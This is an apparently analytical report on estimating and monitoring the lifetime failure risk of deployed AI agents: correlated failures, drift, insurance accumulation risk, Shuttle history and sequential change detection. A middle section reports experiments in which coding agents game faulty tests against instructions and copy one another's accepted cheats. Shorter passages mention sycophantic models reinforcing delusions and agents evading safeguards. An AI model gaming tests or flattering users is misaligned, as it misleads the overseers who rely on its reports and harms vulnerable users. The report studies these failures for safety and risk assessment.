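Whether the shared flaw is better or worse depends on the harm. If a single failure would be an irreversible disaster, only the chance of the first one matters, and the shared flaw is much better, at 1.0% against 4.9%. If each failure costs a fixed sum, the expected loss is the same in both columns. If an organisation can recover from one or two failures but not from five, the shared flaw is about two million times as likely to ruin it.

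Bunching also makes the early record more informative. A flawed deployment fails about once a year, so a first year without a failure lowers the chance of the flaw from 1% to 0.37%. On these assumptions, a single failure would prove that the flaw exists. Developers who noticed that failure and shut the system down immediately would avoid about four of the five expected failures.

### Copies of one model

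Failures of copies running side by side can be dependent in the same ways as failures in successive years, except that there may be no time to react between one failure and the next. Suppose that 100 companies each run the example deployment for five years. If failures are independent, the expected total is five. At least one failure is almost certain, and there is only a 0.2% chance of more than 12. If all the copies have the same two safeguards, with the same 1 in 100 chance of a shared flaw, the expected total is still five. But there is a 99% chance that no company has a failure, and a 1% chance that nearly every company does, with about 500 failures in total.

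In June 2026, for example, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 driverless taxis, almost its entire American fleet, to fix their software. The cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The American road-safety regulator said every recalled car had the fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

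Thirteen incidents among 3,900 cars is only one for every 300. The fault did no harm until a car came across a closed work zone, so the company could find it before it had shown up in most of the fleet. A shared flaw is much more dangerous when the copies also share its trigger. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), citing traffic police in the Chinese city of Wuhan, reports that more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped there at once on 31 March 2026, trapping some passengers for up to 90 minutes. The cause was still unclear some days later. One possibility is a lost connection to a central server, which could stop that many cars together.

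An update can have the same effect on a language model. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many people found the model so sycophantic that it reinforced users' delusions (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*).

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies can also fail together because one copy's bad behavior spreads to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. An agent is one session of a model, counted again in each round of a longer experiment. The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed the faulty test,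 or stop and report the problem. It cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

In many of the experiments, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or not.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
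| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

In the last row, the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record with their labels, and a third of the agents that read them still cheated. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheats' acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an accepted cheat looks like permission and because any cheat, accepted or not, shows them a method that works. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better than labelling them, but nobody has tested this.

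Vaid tested how far cheating spreads from one agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheats after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Warnings were much less effective in teams where the record already showed the cheat as accepted. In those teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

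Cheating sometimes carried over to a new task. In one experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

About 80% of the sessions used a single OpenAI model, and the results differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model copies more may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

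Spreading raises the expected number of failures as well as bunching them, whereas a shared flaw only bunches them. A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and then seen 94% in some teams. The union bound doesn't protect against this because it is calculated from each agent's failure rate, and the test measured that rate for agents working alone rather than in teams.

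Suppose that in the example deployment each dangerous action leads other agents to make r copies of it on average, and that each copy leads to r more. The total for each original action is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.9, the 500 dangerous actions become 5,000, and the expected number of failures rises from 0.05 to 0.5. If the safeguards fail independently on each copy, the lifetime risk is 39%. If they fail on every copy of an action whenever they fail on the original, the risk stays at 4.9%, but a deployment that has any failures has about ten on average. If r is 1 or more, the expected number of dangerous actions has no limit, and the copying continues until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it.

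Cheating has also spread outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. Their platform automatically stored every accepted proof in a shared library, so agents that went there to learn good technique found fraudulent proofs. The platform's ordinary design therefore exposed agents to cheating that had been accepted, which is what drove copying in Vaid's teams.

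In multi-agent safety incidents, it is hard to tell how much the agents influenced one another and how much they were already alike. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a message board. They would probably not have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat. The difference matters for prevention because isolating the agents from one another stops the spread but does not remove a disposition they all share.

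### Accumulation risk in insurance

Insurers use the term *accumulation risk* for the danger that one event produces claims from many customers at once. Ordinary insurance depends on averaging. If losses are mostly independent, an insurer's total losses come closer to the expected figure as it gains customers. The table uses the 100 companies to show what happens when losses are not mostly independent. It gives the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of failures typically is from its average.

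| Companies insured | Expected failures | Standard deviation, independent failures | Standard deviation, possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 22 | 5,000 |

If failures are independent, the spread shrinks from 45% of the average to 4.5% as the insurer covers more companies. With the shared flaw, it stays at about ten times the average no matter how many sign up.

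Suppose each failure costs $1 million. An insurer of 100 companies should expect to pay $5 million, or $50,000 per company. If the failures are independent, a reserve of $12 million will be enough 99.8% of the time. If the companies might share the flaw, there is a 1% chance of a bill of around $500 million.

Trout and colleagues list several sources of accumulation risk for AI agents. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one provider's model could affect thousands of insured businesses. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that the agents run on. A single court ruling could make many AI companies liable at once, and agents from different businesses could trigger failures in one another. The risk is lower because each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup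 from another provider. A backup helps when a model goes offline but is less useful when the model keeps running and gives bad answers that nobody notices.

For now, insurers limit their losses by capping what each policy pays, usually at tens of millions of dollars, and by excluding some shared causes, such as a large outage at a model provider. In the example, a cap of $1 million per company would cut the worst-case payout from about $500 million to at most $100 million, and excluding shared flaws would cut it to zero. Neither measure prevents failures, so the companies would bear the rest of the loss themselves, when all of them need money at once.

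Trout and colleagues want insurers to build catastrophe models instead, like those that estimate the losses from a once-in-100-year or once-in-250-year hurricane. An insurer that looked only at the average for the 100 companies would expect five failures and miss the 500 that occur in the worst 1% of outcomes. To build a catastrophe model, insurers would need to know which customers depend on the same AI models, cloud services and tools, but nobody tracks this systematically.

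Insurers have judged a new technology well with little data before. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and that a later study found this was the right order of magnitude. They contrast it with a government estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure for core melts, although the two estimates may not cover exactly the same events. They attribute the insurers' success partly to their engineers and frequent plant inspections.

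Spreading customers over different models would reduce the number of failures that a single flaw can cause. If the 100 companies split equally among four versions of the system, each with its own 1 in 100 chance of a flaw, a single flaw would cause about 125 failures instead of 500. But the chance that at least one version is flawed would rise from 1% to about 4%, so the expected number of failures would still be five. Spreading customers helps only if the versions have different flaws, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

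## Failure rates that change during a deployment

Few systems stay the same in service, because engineers repair faults, owners find new uses and suppliers replace parts. *Drift* is a change in a deployed system's failure rate caused by updates, new uses, new users or a changed environment. The example deployment's lifetime risk of 4.9% assumes five years without drift.

### Rising and falling rates

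The formula for a varying hazard rate already covers this case. If the rate changes once a year, the area under its graph is the sum of each year's expected failures. The example has 0.01 expected failures in its first year. Suppose that the agent attempts dangerous actions twice as often each year, going from 1 task in 10,000 in the first year to 1 in 625 in the fifth:

0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.31

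1 − exp(−0.31) = 27%

More than half of the expected failures fall in the fifth year. The risk of a failure in the first two years is only 3%, so the developers would probably see none before the rate had risen substantially. The five-year risk also depends heavily on how fast the rate rises, and would be 99.4% if the rate doubled every six months.

The table compares this with other patterns, all with 0.01 expected failures in the first year.

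| Failure rate | Five years | Fifty years | Unlimited life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each year | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| First-year rate divided by the number of the year | 2.3% | 4.4% | 100% |
| Constant | 4.9% | 39% | 100% |
| Rises each year by the first-year amount | 14% | above 99.99% | 100% |
| Doubles each year | 27% | 100% | 100% |

Over an unlimited life, the total risk stays below 100% only if the area under the graph is finite. A constant rate, even a low one, makes a failure certain eventually, and so does a rate that falls towards zero too slowly. In the first row, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, so the risk levels off at 2%. In the second row, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the risk approaches 100%, although it takes about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%.

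Developers often won't know whether the failure rate will rise or fall. If they think yearly halving and yearly doubling are equally likely, the average lifetime risk across the two cases is 14%, midway between 1.9% for halving and 27% for doubling. This is higher than the 4.9% for a constant rate because doubling adds much more risk than halving removes.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011. It lost Challenger and its crew on the 25th flight, in 1986, and Columbia and its crew in 2003. Near the end of the programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model, which included the lessons of both accidents, to calculate what the risk had been at earlier milestones.

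The figures below come from two accounts of that work. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays the newspaper Florida Today's report of the odds, and *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the size of the main changes.

| Period | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
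|---|---|
| First nine flights | 1 in 9 |
| Next 16, ending with Challenger | 1 in 10 |
| After the redesign that followed Challenger | About 40% lower |
| After a change in how workers applied foam insulation | About 80% higher than just before the change |
| After the repairs that followed Columbia | About 35% lower than just before that accident |
| Last flights | 1 in 90 |

(Benjamin and colleagues put the very first flight at 1 in 12.)

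The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated Challenger, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* cites a NASA director who gave the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000.

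| Estimate | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|
| Managers, 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 22% |
| NASA's assessment in hindsight | 94% |

The managers' figure didn't come from flight data. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones) describes a study which found that solid-fuel boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40. NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 instead, or even 1 in 10,000. The Shuttle's own record couldn't have supported such a figure either. By the formula behind the rule of three, the 24 successful flights before Challenger put the upper limit on the failure rate at 12% per flight, so the true rate could have been 1 in 10.

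The hindsight figures also come from a model and may be too high. They imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, and NASA had one. The discrepancy is small, since the chance of one loss or none under the model was about 25%. The engineers' estimate was far better than the managers', but still ten times too low if the later model is roughly right.

Some changes also raised the shuttle's risk. NASA changed the foam to comply with a workplace-safety directive to stop using Freon, and the change unexpectedly caused many more pieces of foam to hit the spacecraft. A piece of foam later broke Columbia's wing. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a follow-up article, lists other increases. NASA deliberately disabled the ejection seats, an engine upgrade unintentionally raised the risk, and managers traded safety margin for performance.

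Feynman found that NASA's standards drifted too. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, which the designers had never intended, and officials took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. NASA also loosened its standards for the main engines. Its original rule let an engine fly for only half as long as two sample engines had run without failing. For one set of turbine blades, NASA later set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the point at which the earliest cracks had appeared in tests.

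### Learning from accidents

Engineers often assume that a new system's failure rate falls smoothly as they find and fix its faults. Benjamin and colleagues fitted such curves to the Shuttle and three families of uncrewed rockets. In all four, the chance of losing the vehicle halved about every 40 flights. They suggest that the pace was similar because each programme removed a fault as soon as its cause showed itself. For the Shuttle, the chance of a loss on flight number x was

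0.13 × exp(−0.018x)

This rate falls fast enough that the expected number of losses over an unlimited number of flights stays finite, at 0.13 ÷ 0.018, or about 7.2. The chance of at least one loss is still 99.9%. A finite expected number guarantees only that the lifetime risk is below 100%, possibly by very little.

The curve also fits the accident record poorly. It implies about 6.5 losses over 135 flights, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 4%. Hamlin found that the risk changed in steps. It barely fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed the main dangers, and the large reductions came only after the two accidents.

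Lessons learned from a disaster can't lower a lifetime risk bound, because the bound is on the chance of at least one disaster. What NASA learned from Challenger made later flights safer, but it didn't change the chance that the Shuttle would have at least one accident. To include a falling failure rate in a lifetime bound, developers need a way to find faults without a disaster, such as testing or studying near misses.

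### Sources of drift in AI systems

Software doesn't wear out, but an AI system's behaviour can change for many other reasons. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that some changes don't appear in the code of the product that uses the model. A provider may release a new version of the model, the product's owner may rewrite the standing instructions, or the documents that the model searches may change.

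Further training can change a model's behaviour in areas the training didn't cover. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews this research. Training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Many businesses train models further for customer service or legal work, so they could cause such a change without intending to.

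An agent's situation can also change while its model stays the same. A new payment tool lets it make mistakes with money that it couldn't make before. New customers may bring riskier tasks, and a public agent may attract attackers once it has something worth stealing. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks can carry a bad habit into later ones, much as the agents in the cheating experiments copied cheats from a shared record. More capable agents get longer tasks with less supervision, and they may be better at getting past safeguards, whether or not they mean to.

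These changes affect different factors in the calculation, so their effects multiply. Each change below is invented and takes effect after two years.

| Change | Expected failures in five years | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| A new model attempts dangerous actions twice as often | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| Tasks that can do serious damage become five times as common | 0.17 | 16% |
| Each safeguard misses 3% of dangerous actions instead of 1% | 0.29 | 25% |
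| All three | 2.72 | 93% |

The change to the safeguards raises the failure rate ninefold, because both safeguards get three times worse. Together, the three changes raise it by a factor of 2 × 5 × 9 = 90. Separate teams could each approve one of these changes as tolerable without anyone calculating the combined effect.

### Changes under one model name

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, was an early attempt to measure drift in commercial models. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded, and found large changes on several tasks. Kaplan notes that they also asked the same version the same questions twice. The two sets of answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other, so a small difference between versions might be due to chance.

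A later comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in ChatGPT-5 reversed between August and October 2025. In each test conversation, one AI model plays a user with delusions or conspiracy theories, and a chatbot replies 20 times. An AI grader scores harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. Another researcher had run the test in August through the interface that programmers use, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of the conversations in October under the same model name. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but by October helpful behaviour was ahead by a similar margin.

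Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and different people ran the two tests. But ChatGPT-4o, tested the same way both times, scored about the same, so the procedure probably didn't cause the reversal. The change was an improvement, at least in these conversations. But an unannounced change in either direction is a problem for a lifetime bound, because the old measurement no longer describes the model in use.

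The results for ChatGPT-4o held up for two months, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that such changes make safety testing practically worthless. However, a tester can't tell from the model's name which results will last.

### An instrument for detecting drift

Kaplan's method, published in October 2026, estimates how large a change a test can reliably detect. It measures a model's *disposition*, meaning its stable tendencies, such as whether it accepts being shut down or seeks more access than its task needs. The procedure has four main steps:

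1. Write 30 questions about one tendency, each in six different wordings.
2. Put every question to the model twice. The two sets of answers come from the same model, so any difference between them is noise.
3. Have a second AI model label each answer as aligned or not.
4. Repeat this on the changed model and compare the results question by question.

Kaplan tested the method by deliberately causing drift. He trained two small open models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful, and then asked them the questions about self-interest. The smallest change the method would catch 80% of the time depended on the model and its settings.

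| Model | Smallest detectable change in self-interest |
|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning before it answers | About 3 percentage points |
| Qwen, with reasoning switched off | 6.5 to 8 points |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | 8 to 11 points |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. On a shorter set of 35 harmful requests, the method could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

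After Qwen was trained on data that was 75% harmful, its aligned answers fell by 30 points with reasoning switched off, but by only 1.2 points, too little to detect, when it reasoned before answering. Operators sometimes turn reasoning down to save money, which could expose drift that the safety tests had missed. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

The experiments covered only chat answers from small models, with drift that Kaplan had caused himself. The method is also much too coarse to update a lifetime bound directly. In the example, dangerous actions rise from 1 to 16 in 10,000 tasks. This change of 0.15 percentage points is about a twentieth of the smallest change the method can detect in the best case. Developers could still use it as a warning that an update has changed the agent's general tendencies and that they should repeat their 30,000 test tasks.

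### Reusing old evidence after an update

Developers usually have some reason to think that an update made the system better, or at least no worse, so treating the updated system as entirely new would waste the old test record. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case. The assessor states how likely it is that the old system's failure rate was below some limit, and how likely it is that the new system is no worse than the old one. The method then finds the least favourable probabilities that fit both statements.

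Suppose the developers in the example are 95% sure that the old agent attempted dangerous actions in at most 1 task in 10,000, and 90% sure that the updated agent is no worse. In the worst case, the 5% chance of being wrong about the old agent and the 10% chance of being wrong about the update never overlap, so there is a 15% chance that nothing limits the updated agent's rate. In the other 85% of cases, the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the method assumes it is exactly 1 in 10,000.

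Before any new tests, the worst possibility for the 15% is an agent that attempts something dangerous on every task and is certain to cause a failure within five years. The lifetime bound is

0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 4.9% = 19%

Now suppose that the updated agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a dangerous action. An agent that misbehaved on every task would have been caught. The worst case is now a moderately bad agent, one good enough to pass the test fairly often but bad enough to do harm later. The least favourable rate turns out to be about 1 in 1,000. Such an agent would pass the test 38% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent at 1 in 10,000, so passing reduces the 15% doubt to about 7%. An agent at 1 in 1,000 also has a 38% chance of causing a failure within five years, which gives

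0.07 × 38% + 0.93 × 4.9% = 7.2%

Without the old record, 1,000 failure-free tasks would leave the lifetime risk at 33% under a uniform prior. Including the old record lowers that estimate considerably, provided the developers can justify their confidence in the update.

| New tasks with no dangerous action | Bound if 90% sure the update is no worse | Bound if 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 57% |
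| 100 | 14% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

The bound never falls below 4.9%, however many tests the new agent passes. The developers have said only that the old agent was probably no worse than 1 in 10,000 and that the new one is probably no worse than the old one, and both statements allow a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and colleagues found the same floor in their examples. The floor disappears if the assessor can assign some probability to the old system having had no faults. That might be reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but it is hard to defend for a large AI model. Once the new agent has passed tens of thousands of tests, its own record may support a smaller bound than this method does.

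### When an improvement makes testing less reassuring

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it can be too optimistic to take the old system's probable failure rates as the starting point for the new system and update them with the new test results. This is true even when the new system is certainly no worse than the old one.

Suppose an old agent is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and a new agent has the same two possible rates. Then 1,000 clean tests practically rule out the higher rate and leave an average failure rate of about 1 in 100,000.

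But the update may have improved only the bad version, from a failure rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The new agent is then never worse than the old one, as promised, but the bad version is much harder to detect. An agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so after a clean record there is a 27% chance the agent is the bad version. The average failure rate is about 1 in 3,600, or 27 times what the shortcut gives.

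### Confidence that a change is safe

The method depends on the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues suggest several grounds for this confidence. For example, adding a check around an otherwise unchanged program justifies high confidence, though the check might introduce a fault. Replacing an agent's model is a far larger change, and the reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour suggests that developers shouldn't assume 90% confidence for such a change without evidence from earlier updates of the same kind.

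The same mathematics should apply when the system stays the same and its environment changes. The assessor then needs confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues cite a case where this belief proved wrong, in which engineers reused the Ariane IV rocket's inertial platform, which tracks the rocket's motion, in Ariane V. A company that moves an agent from drafting emails to managing payments similarly relies on the new task being no more demanding, even if it never updates the model.

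### Testing time and service life

Kirgis and colleagues observe that AI companies update their models many times a year, often without announcing it. The example agent normally does a million tasks a year, so a version that stays in service for three months does 250,000. The table shows how long it would take to gather different amounts of evidence at that pace.

| Rate to support at 95% confidence | Clean tasks needed | Time at the agent's normal pace |
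|---|---|---|
| 1 dangerous action in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 | 11 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.6 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 years |

Only the test in the first row fits comfortably into three months. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but developers still need as much time to write varied tasks and check the results. Evidence from real use accumulates even more slowly. If a version never attempts anything dangerous in its three months of use, that record would support a limit of about 1 in 83,000, but the record is complete only when the version is replaced.

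The safeguards have the same problem. Measuring their joint miss rate precisely enough for a lifetime bound of 8.1% took 100,000 dangerous actions, but the agent attempts only about 25 in three months. The developers would have to construct nearly all of those actions and repeat the measurement whenever an update might change which actions the safeguards miss.

Developers can respond by keeping each version in service longer, or by making smaller changes so that more of the old evidence still applies. They can also claim a higher bound. If each new version had to rely on 1,000 clean tasks and 90% confidence that it was no worse than a well-tested predecessor, the bound of 7.2% would apply only to the first update. A second update on the same terms would raise the bound, because the doubts about both updates would add up.

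## Monitoring a deployed system and revising its bound

A lifetime bound claimed at release depends on what the developers knew then. Once the system is in use, its record may justify lowering the bound or show that the failure rate has risen. But the usual confidence limits assume that developers fix the number of tests in advance and calculate the limit once, whereas developers who monitor a system recalculate it every week.

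### The cost of looking repeatedly

Suppose an agent attempts dangerous actions at a rate just above 1 in 10,000, and its developers run 30,000 tasks hoping to show that the rate is lower. By the rule of three, there is a 5% chance that they see no dangerous action and make a false claim. If they do see one, they continue to 47,000 tasks, where they can still make the claim if they have seen only one in total. If they have seen more, they continue to 63,000, where they can make it with a total of two. Each calculation is correct on its own, but having three chances to make the false claim raises the overall probability of making it above 5%.

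| Developers give up after | Chance of a false claim |
|---|---|
| 30,000 tasks | 5% |
| 47,000 tasks | 7.6% |
| 63,000 tasks | 9.4% |

If they never give up, they are certain to make the false claim eventually.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses simulated data to show that repeated checks make an error more likely. An ordinary limit with a 10% error rate was wrong in about 10% of runs when checked once. When it was rechecked as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among the checks restores the guarantee, but it makes the limits looser than necessary because it ignores the similarity between successive checks.

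### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of confidence limits, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that every one of them is correct. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give methods for many kinds of data. For a simple failure rate, Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016), in *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*, use a formula that Herbert Robbins published in 1970. After s failures in n tests, the analyst keeps every rate p for which

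(n + 1) × C(n, s) × pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ > 0.05

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose which s tests fail. With no failures, the upper limit is about

ln(20(n + 1)) ÷ n

The formula works like a series of bets. A gambler who thinks the rate is not p starts with $1 and bets on each test at odds that would be fair if the rate were p. If the rate is p, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The analyst therefore rules out p once the gambler has $20. The chance of wrongly ruling out p stays at or below 5%, even if the analyst checks the gambler's total after every test.

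| Tests with no failures | Limit for a single look | Limit valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 59,000 |

In the example deployment, this would raise the lifetime bound from 4.9% to 20%. The increase is large partly because the gambler spreads the money evenly over every rate from 0 to 100%, and most of those rates are implausibly high for a rare failure. Ding and colleagues allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of error but found that the chance of wrongly placing a rate below 5% was only about 1 in 22,000 over 50,000 trials. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) notes that statisticians have since developed sharper sequences.

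Developers who expect to see no dangerous actions also have a simple alternative. They can check the ordinary limit of 3/n after every task, provided they commit in advance to freezing it at the first dangerous action. The claim can then be false only if the agent gets through a long clean run by luck, which has a 5% chance. However, nothing they observe after that first action can lower the limit.

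### Tracking a deployed model's errors

All these limits assume a constant failure rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to find out whether a deployed model has become worse. Many changes in a model's inputs are harmless, so their method watches the errors instead:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled examples before deployment and calculate an upper limit on it.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points.
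3. As the correct answers for deployed cases arrive, keep recalculating a lower limit on the error rate in use, with a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

In one experiment, a network trained to read handwritten digits received distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of ten points. Only shifting the digits' position consistently harmed the network's performance, though this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In another experiment, a classifier listed the possible labels for each photograph, and only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently made it leave out the right label too often. The method also worked in a simulation where the mix of cases changed after every 200 observations.

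Monitoring needs true labels, which for an AI agent means that somebody must check whether each task did harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces this work by combining a small number of true labels with machine-generated ones.

A long good record can also delay the alarm, because when the error rate varies, the method tracks its average since deployment. Suppose a model errs on 2% of its first 100,000 tasks and on 10% after that, and the alarm level is 5%. The average reaches 5% only after another 60,000 tasks.

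### Detecting a change

Change detectors solve this problem by giving little weight to the distant past. The standard one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

1. Choose the old rate, p₀, and a higher rate worth catching, p₁.
2. When the event happens, add ln(p₁/p₀) to a running total. For each task without it, subtract about p₁ − p₀.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, b.

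In the example deployment, the safeguards stop nearly all dangerous actions, and the developers can count the ones they stop. Suppose the old rate is 1 in 10,000 tasks and the rate worth catching is 1 in 1,000. Each blocked action then adds 2.3 to the total, and every 1,000 tasks without one subtract 0.9. Because of the reset, two years with few blocked actions can't offset a later week with many.

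*Beyond boundaries* (2024) credits Gary Lorden with developing the first theory of how to balance false alarms against the worst-case detection delay in 1971. One of his results implies that CUSUM with threshold b runs for at least eᵇ tasks on average before raising a false alarm. A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives an average of at least about a million tasks, or a year, between false alarms. Unlike the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

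The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per task after the change, as *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) explains. For rare events the average gain is

p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) − (p₁ − p₀)

or 0.0014 per task here, so the alarm comes after about 10,000 tasks, just under four days. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 to the threshold and only 17% to the delay.

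Detecting a change takes a number of observations, so more frequent checks shorten the delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that a delay of 60 observations is two months for a daily check but one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second. If the developers checked only one task in ten, a four-day delay would become more than five weeks.

### The risk added before shutdown

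A jump in the failure rate adds risk only until somebody stops the system. By the union bound, that risk is at most the expected number of failures in the period:

added risk ≈ new failure rate × (tasks before the alarm + tasks before shutdown)

The table assumes that 1 dangerous action in 10,000 still gets past both safeguards, and that the developers tuned a detector to each size of jump.

| Jump in dangerous actions | Tasks before the alarm | Added risk, instant shutdown | Added risk, shutdown after a day |
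|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 360,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 times | 34,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 times | 400 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

The smallest jump adds the most risk because it takes months to detect, though half of the 0.7% risk would have existed without the jump. For the largest jump, nearly all the risk comes from the day it takes to shut the system down, so a better detector would hardly help. If a tenfold jump at the end of the first year went unnoticed, the risk over the remaining four years would be 33%.

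The developers won't know the size of the jump in advance. They can run all four detectors at once, but this may produce up to four times as many false alarms.

The old rate of 1 in 10,000 is only an upper limit. If the true rate is 1 in a million, it could rise a hundredfold without setting off any of the detectors. The lifetime bound would still hold, because it already allowed for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

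### Watching commoner events

The same detector would be useless if it counted the failures themselves. If the failure rate jumped from one in 100 million tasks to one in 10 million, the expected delay before an alarm would be about 98 million tasks. The agent would take 98 years to do that many and would cause about ten disasters in that time. Even an alarm at the first failure would come too late for a lifetime bound, which limits the chance of any failure at all.

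Developers must therefore watch more common events whose rate tends to rise with the failure rate, such as blocked actions or the kind of near misses that nuclear regulators score. This assumes that the relationship between the two rates is stable. In the example, it means assuming that one dangerous action in 10,000 continues to get past both safeguards.

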